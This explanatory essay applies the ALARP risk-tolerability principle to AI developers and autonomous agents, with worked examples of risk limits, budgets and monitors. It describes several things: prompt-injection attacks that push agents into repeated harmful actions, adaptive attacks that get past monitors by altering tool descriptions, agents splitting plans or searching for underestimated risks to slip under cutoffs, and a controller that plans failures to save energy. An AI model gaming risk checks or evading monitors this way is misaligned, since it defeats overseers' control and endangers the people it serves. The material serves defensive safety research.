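A developer may argue that withholding its model would achieve nothing, because a competitor would soon release one just as dangerous. This argument has a legitimate basis in ALARP, where the benefit of a precaution is measured by how much it reduces risk.

But because the harm is so large, this argument works only if rivals would create almost all of the danger anyway. Suppose a new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, and rivals would create 99% of that danger if the developer held back. Holding back would still reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is worth £16 billion. Even if rivals would create 99.99% of the danger, the benefit would be about £160 million. The developer would have to prove what its competitors would do, and it has an obvious incentive to assume they would create the danger anyway.

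The argument also works better against stopping altogether than against most safeguards. A careless rival may reduce the benefit of protecting a model from theft or blocking requests for help with biological weapons, but rarely removes it.

Another problem with measuring risk against competitors, Ziosi and colleagues warn, is that each company may find only a small "marginal risk" compared with models already available while the total danger keeps growing. If every new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, the model released after twenty such increases is nearly seven times as dangerous as the first.

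The best reply is a rule that binds all competitors, as the 1974 Act does for British employers. This is harder when some competitors are in other countries. A careful developer might then reduce the total risk by staying in the race, for example by showing others how to build better safeguards. But the race itself is also dangerous. Competitive dynamics were among the five most severe risks in a survey by Saeri and colleagues, and the experts surveyed gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

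### When a precaution also costs lives

Delaying a useful technology also harms people. An AI that speeds up medical research could save people who would die during a pause, so a developer may want to count the benefits lost to delay when weighing a precaution. ALARP already counts a company's lost income, so it would be odd to leave out its customers' lives.

Delay could still be justified after counting those lives. Suppose a year's delay means that a million people die whom AI would have saved. Because there are lives on both sides, the monetary value of a life cancels out, and the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,200. A disproportion factor of 10 would lower that threshold to 1 in 82,000. But a large factor is harder to justify here, because its main purpose is to stop a company from saving money by putting other people at risk. A regulator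 could apply the factor to the developer's lost profits but not to the lives lost through delay.

The conclusion then depends on how much safer the delay would make the model, which is as uncertain as the original risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertainty and to harms and public benefits that are hard to quantify. A developer could reach almost any conclusion by choosing optimistic forecasts of which diseases its model will cure.

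ALARP requires developers to weigh each precaution separately, and most precautions wouldn't delay all of AI's benefits. A filter might stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons and wrongly refuse one legitimate researcher in 10,000. The developer could count the refused researchers' lost work against the filter, but not all the medicines that AI might help to discover, because the filter would leave almost all of that research unaffected.

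## How could an AI agent be given a limit on risk instead of an absolute ban?

A developer can weigh its safeguards before release, but an AI agent then makes thousands of choices that nobody reviews, so it needs its own rule about how much risk it may take. A ban on any action that could cause harm doesn't work because waiting carries risk too, as in the example of the agent that maintains a clinic's computers.

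Suppose that agent can upgrade the clinic's appointment software in four ways, or leave it alone. Each action *a* has a value to the clinic, v(a), and a probability, p(a), of a serious harm such as losing the patients' records. The designers set the cost of this harm at H = £2 million. They choose an upper limit on risk (U = 1 in 10,000), a cutoff for negligible risk (c = 1 in a million) and a disproportion factor (k = 10). The regulators' rules then become the following instructions.

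| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | Choose the smallest p(a), and use v(a) only to break ties |
| Strict priority with a cutoff | Treat p(a) as zero if it is below c, then apply strict priority |
| Expected value | Choose the largest v(a) − p(a) × H |
| ALARP | Discard any action with p(a) above U. Then move from action a to a safer action b, unless v(a) − v(b) is greater than k × [p(a) − p(b)] × H |

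### Five options and four answers

In this example, action A upgrades every computer at once, B does the same overnight, C tests the upgrade and then installs it in stages, and D upgrades one spare machine. The second-to-last column shows the value minus the expected harm, and the last column shows the value minus 10 times the expected harm.

| Action | Value | Risk | Expected harm | Value minus harm | Value minus 10 × harm |
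|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | £400 | £600 | −£3,000 |
| B | £900 | 5 in 100,000 | £100 | £800 | −£100 |
| C | £700 | 1 in 100,000 | £20 | £680 | £500 |
| D | £100 | 1 in 10 million | £0.20 | £99.80 | £98 |
| Inaction | £0 | 1 in 100 million | £0.02 | −£0.02 | −£0.20 |

Under strict priority, the agent chooses inaction because it has the lowest risk. Compared with D, the clinic loses £100 to avoid 18p of expected harm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which sets out axioms for such rules, describes how they rank even the tiniest gain in safety above any gain in reward.

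With a cutoff, D and inaction both count as having no risk, so the agent chooses D for its higher value. But it still rejects C, giving up £600 to avoid £19.80 of expected harm. If D's risk rose to just over one in a million, the agent would go back to doing nothing.

Expected value favours B, at £800.

Under ALARP, the agent must reject A because its risk of 2 in 10,000 is over the limit. Moving from B to C loses £200 of value and avoids £80 of expected harm. The agent must make this move because the loss is less than ten times the harm avoided, which is £800. Moving from C to D would lose £600, which is more than ten times the harm avoided (£198), so the agent stays at C. It doesn't have to switch from C to inaction either, because that would lose £700 and ten times the harm avoided is £199.80.

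The agent has to compare all the options, because the order of comparison can change the result. If it compared B directly with D, moving would lose £800 for a weighted benefit of £998, so the rule would require it. The agent would then be stuck at D, because the rule only allows moves to safer actions. The agent can avoid this by choosing the action within the limit that has the highest figure in the last column. ALARP with a fixed factor is then the same as valuing the harm at £20 million and adding an upper limit.

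The limit makes no difference here, because A has the worst score anyway. If A were worth £10,000, its score would be £6,000, and only the limit would rule it out. The agent would still choose C if k were anywhere between 2.5 and about 30 instead of 10, but if k were 2 it would choose B.

Sometimes every option exceeds the limit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lets a car exceed its "maximum acceptable risk" only if it has no alternative. For example, a car may not overtake cyclists if the risk exceeds the limit, because it can stay behind them. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) has a similar fallback, in which the agent finds the plans with the lowest risk and picks the most valuable one.

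A designer who wants safety to have strict priority can also soften that priority without a fixed cutoff. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a "slack", which lets the agent take any action close enough to the best one available. If every option carried a risk of at least 1 in 50,000, no risk would fall below a cutoff of one in a million, and the agent would still have to take the safest option. A slack of one in a million would let it choose a more useful action that was almost as safe.

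### How learning algorithms handle a limit

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Some versions impose a zero-risk rule. *Assured RL* (2020), for example, requires the probability of damage to be zero. That rule can work in a simple environment where some actions are harmless, but none of the clinic's five options would satisfy it.

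Constrained reinforcement learning is more flexible. The agent earns rewards and incurs safety costs, and must keep its expected total cost within a limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the usual method. The algorithm multiplies the costs by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight when the agent exceeds the limit.

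This price resembles the £20 million in the ALARP calculation, but it depends on the risk budget instead of the damage. Suppose the clinic's agent must keep its average risk to 1 in 10,000. It earns the most, £933 on average, by choosing A a third of the time and B otherwise, which uses the whole budget. The price that produces this mixture is about £667,000 per harm, a third of the harm's actual value. If A were unavailable, B would fit within the budget and the price would fall to zero.

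Constrained learning therefore works like a plain risk limit, and gives the agent no reason to move from B to C. Designers could add the ALARP duty by also subtracting ten times the expected harm from the reward. They would have to apply the limit to each choice to stop the agent from offsetting a dangerous choice with safer ones.

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole task. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a robot must stay within a safe set of states from start to finish with at least a stated probability. This differs from limiting the average loss. If the clinic's agent loses ten records in 1,000 days, the average is the same whether it loses them all on one day or one on each of ten days. A chance constraint that allows one bad day in 500 would permit the first pattern but not the second.

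An agent under a chance constraint may also need to remember what has already happened, because an agent that has used most of its safety budget should act differently from one that has used none. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the agent's choices depend on the history of the task as well as the current situation.

A chance constraint can encourage failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time while using as little energy as possible. The standard controller planned to fail on some trips, because a failed trip used little energy, and took a long, safe route on the others. It used the permitted failure rate of up to 40% to lower its average energy use.

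Schmid and colleagues changed the objective to count only the cost of successful trips. In simulations of 1,000 trips, the average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The new objective removes the reward for failing, but it still doesn't require the robot to succeed more than 60% of the time.

The closest match to the tolerability framework is a driving controller in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024). It has a hard risk threshold that the car may not exceed and a lower, soft threshold. Between the two, the penalty is proportional to the risk above the soft threshold. Below the soft threshold there is no penalty, so the controller ignores easy improvements, much as an inspector does when a risk is broadly acceptable.

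### Where researchers use the terms themselves

No published reinforcement learning algorithm appears to use ALARP by name. Researchers mostly apply the term to people's decisions about an AI system. The 2021 review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* uses it to decide when engineers may stop looking for situations that could confuse a self-driving car, because nobody can find them all. But the review leaves open how to estimate the remaining risk, which engineers would need to know before applying ALARP.

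*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, co-written by HSE staff, uses the example of an image classifier that checks X-rays of welds for faults. A human inspector costs £350 per image. A hybrid system, which sends an image to the inspector only if the classifier flags one of the more serious faults, costs about £44 for a sound weld but over £3,400 for a cracked one, because missing a crack is so expensive. If the three kinds of fault are equally common, the hybrid is the best choice when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

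The same calculation shows how much testing is worthwhile. For 100 images of welds with one particular fault, better knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. The risk counts as ALARP once further testing would cost more than its benefit, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £51,070 on testing.

*CASEL* (2026) applies a test close to ALARP to an agent's individual steps. Before using a tool, the agent multiplies the cost of a check by a weight, and runs the check if the expected harm it would prevent is greater than the result. A weight of 0.1 is equivalent to a disproportion factor of 10. If a check costs £200 and would prevent £80 of expected harm, the agent runs it, because £80 is more than a tenth of £200.

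*CASEL* also uses past actions to calculate an upper bound on the risk of the steps an agent takes without a check. The standard formula it builds on is too loose for very small risks. A designer using it would need about 150 million past actions without harm to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, while the usual calculation for failure-free tests requires only about 30,000.

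*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a decision theory in which an agent rejects an option only when another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In some cases this lets the agent ignore a tiny chance of an enormous loss, as a de minimis threshold would. The theory considers sets of outcomes together, so relabelling one asbestos risk as two doesn't change the answer. But it gives designers no fixed cutoff to program, because whether a risk can be ignored depends on the other stakes and on how uncertain the agent's wider situation already is.

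### A million negligible actions

A cutoff that is reasonable for one action can be dangerous for an agent that acts constantly. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a million actions is:

**1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%**

An agent that acts once a second takes a million actions in less than 12 days. Each action would be allowed under the clinic's cutoff, but together they would cause one £2 million harm on average.

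The usual remedy is a risk budget for the whole task. The agent, or a program that monitors it, adds up the risk of each step, and the agent stops before the total exceeds the budget. This keeps the chance of at least one harm within the budget, because that chance can't be greater than the sum of the individual chances. A budget of 1 in 10,000 would allow up to 100 actions with a risk of 1 in a million each.

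*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of this kind against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to make each restart, but together they keep the service offline. In *RATION*, a separate monitor enforces limits from the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and compares the agent's activity with normal runs of similar tasks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on two sets of tests as the researchers added controls.

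| Controls in use | AgentDyn | DTap (telecom tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Also limits on total activity, based on normal runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on totals helped a lot on AgentDyn but much less on the telecom tasks, where most of the benefit came from the controls on single actions and tools. The monitor also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, a missing web page led undefended agents to take unauthorised steps, such as trying addresses nobody had asked for, in 83.3% of runs. With the monitor, this fell to zero, and the agent still completed every task in which no error occurred.

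However, the limits on total activity count tool calls and the amount of text processed, which don't measure the chance of harm, so they are not a true risk budget. They also rise by 50% each time the monitor intervenes, so after six interventions a limit is more than 11 times its original level.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a risk budget that doesn't grow. Before each step, the system samples several possible results, scores how dangerous each one is, and averages the worst, giving more weight to the most dangerous. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the step and tries another. After repeated failures, it ends the task with a safe default response.

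With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the system reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's own prompt from 69.8% to 48.4%. When Pan and colleagues removed only the budget, the rate rose to 81.25%. That was worse than having no defence, so comparing 81.25% with 48.4% exaggerates how much the budget adds. Smaller budgets also blocked more harmless steps.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a financial limit on risk. Each action draws on a reserve of money according to how much riskier it is than a fixed safe alternative. If the reserve can't cover an action, the system substitutes a safer one or refers the decision elsewhere. Fixing the alternative in advance matters, because an agent could otherwise make almost any action look safe by comparing it with something reckless.

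Like any limit, a budget also needs the ALARP test. For two upgrades at the clinic, a budget of 1 in 10,000 would let the agent choose B twice, even though choosing C twice would use only a fifth of the budget. The designers must also limit the number of tasks, because 10,000 tasks that each use their full budget of 1 in 10,000 together have a 63% chance of causing at least one harm.

### Splitting a plan to stay under the cutoff

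An agent can also get around a cutoff by dividing its plan. Action A has a risk of 2 in 10,000, which is above the clinic's upper limit. If the agent can split it into 400 steps, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million, a rule that checks steps one at a time allows them all. The agent could do this without intending to cheat. If training rewards finished upgrades and penalises only steps above the cutoff, the agent may learn that small steps work better.

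An agent would find it harder to avoid the ALARP price by splitting its plan into small steps. Each step carries £1 of expected harm, which counts as £10, and contributes £2.50 of value. The plan still scores −£3,000 however finely the agent divides it. This protection depends on the factor of 10 staying constant. HSE's factor falls to 1 or 2 for very low risks, so an agent that applied HSE's factor to each step could reduce the price of its plan by splitting it.

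Some proposed controls for agents have a similar weakness. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives each tool a risk score of 0, 1 or 4 and prefers plans with a lower total. A plan that uses only low-risk tools scores 0, however many it uses. The paper acknowledges that individually harmless tools may be dangerous together.

An agent might look up customer records to summarise feedback, then share the summary with a team. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a similar task to show how a series of reasonable steps can leak data. Its monitor tracks which data the agent has seen, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It uses this information to estimate the chance that the task will eventually break a safety rule, and can then intervene before the final, harmful step.

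The total risk also depends on whether the agent can save its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dangerous task with several stages. Suppose a task has four stages, each attempt at a stage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the agent gets 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1 in 240,000, roughly 40,000 times higher.

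Whether a model keeps its progress after a failure affects what a safety test can show. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a model that fails ten tests at each of four stages. If failures erase all progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the model being no more capable in real use than in the tests.

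Somebody other than the agent therefore has to define the task and keep a running total of its risk, just as a regulator decides what counts as one plant. *LAP* (2026), a set of rules for AI agents that run laboratory equipment, divides this work between the instruments and a central coordinator. Each instrument's software rejects commands that would exceed the instrument's physical limits, and the coordinator looks for steps that are safe separately but dangerous in combination. If an agent can delegate work to other agents, they all need to share one risk budget, or the agent could increase its allowance by creating more helpers.

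### Searching for an underestimate

A budget or limit is only as reliable as the risk estimates it uses, and an agent that searches through many plans will tend to find ones whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose the clinic's agent considers plans that all have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If the estimator correctly rejects 98% of such plans, each one has a 2% chance of passing. If the agent checks 100 of them and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. Since all of these plans exceed the limit, a more thorough search makes the agent more likely to choose one that is too risky.

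A disproportion factor gives little protection against a missed danger, as at Buncefield. If the reported risk is 1 in 100 million, for example, ten times the expected harm is only 20p.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated risk, a known problem in constrained learning, as a key reason that agents break their safety limits during training. The proposed remedy is to store dangerous situations the agent has already met and add a penalty when it approaches similar ones. In experiments, this significantly reduced violations, with performance comparable to other methods. The penalty doesn't cover dangers unlike any of those stored.

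Other methods make the estimates deliberately pessimistic. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the risk estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several estimators and adds a margin that grows with their disagreement. If four estimators put a plan's risk at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 11 in 100,000, the average is 3 in 100,000, which is within the clinic's limit. Adding twice the standard deviation raises the figure to 11 in 100,000, so the agent rejects the plan. But estimators trained on the same data may all underestimate the same danger, and the margin would then be too small.

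Caution also makes agents less useful. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) simulated a car turning left at a junction. With a strict risk limit, the car avoided collisions but waited longer. With a looser limit, it succeeded less often, partly because it misjudged what other drivers would do. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that cautious agents sometimes fail to reach their goal. Its method encourages agents to explore uncertain options by using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. That may be sensible in a simulator, but it would be unwise where a mistake could destroy a clinic's only copy of its records.

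Designers can also assign the risk estimate to a system separate from the agent. In *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, a "Guardian" model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the system blocks any action that scores above a threshold set from earlier examples. The agent can't change the score, but if it can keep trying, it may still find actions whose risk the Guardian underrates. Limiting the number of attempts makes this less likely. With the 98% estimator, an agent has about an 8% chance of getting a dangerous plan approved in four attempts, compared with 87% in 100 attempts.

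Du and colleagues tested a monitor against attackers who search for its weaknesses. On the telecom tasks, ordinary attacks had succeeded 6.4% of the time. Two automated methods that used feedback to repeatedly adjust their attacks raised this to 12.0% and 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the monitor treated as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, each method succeeded 1.2% of the time.
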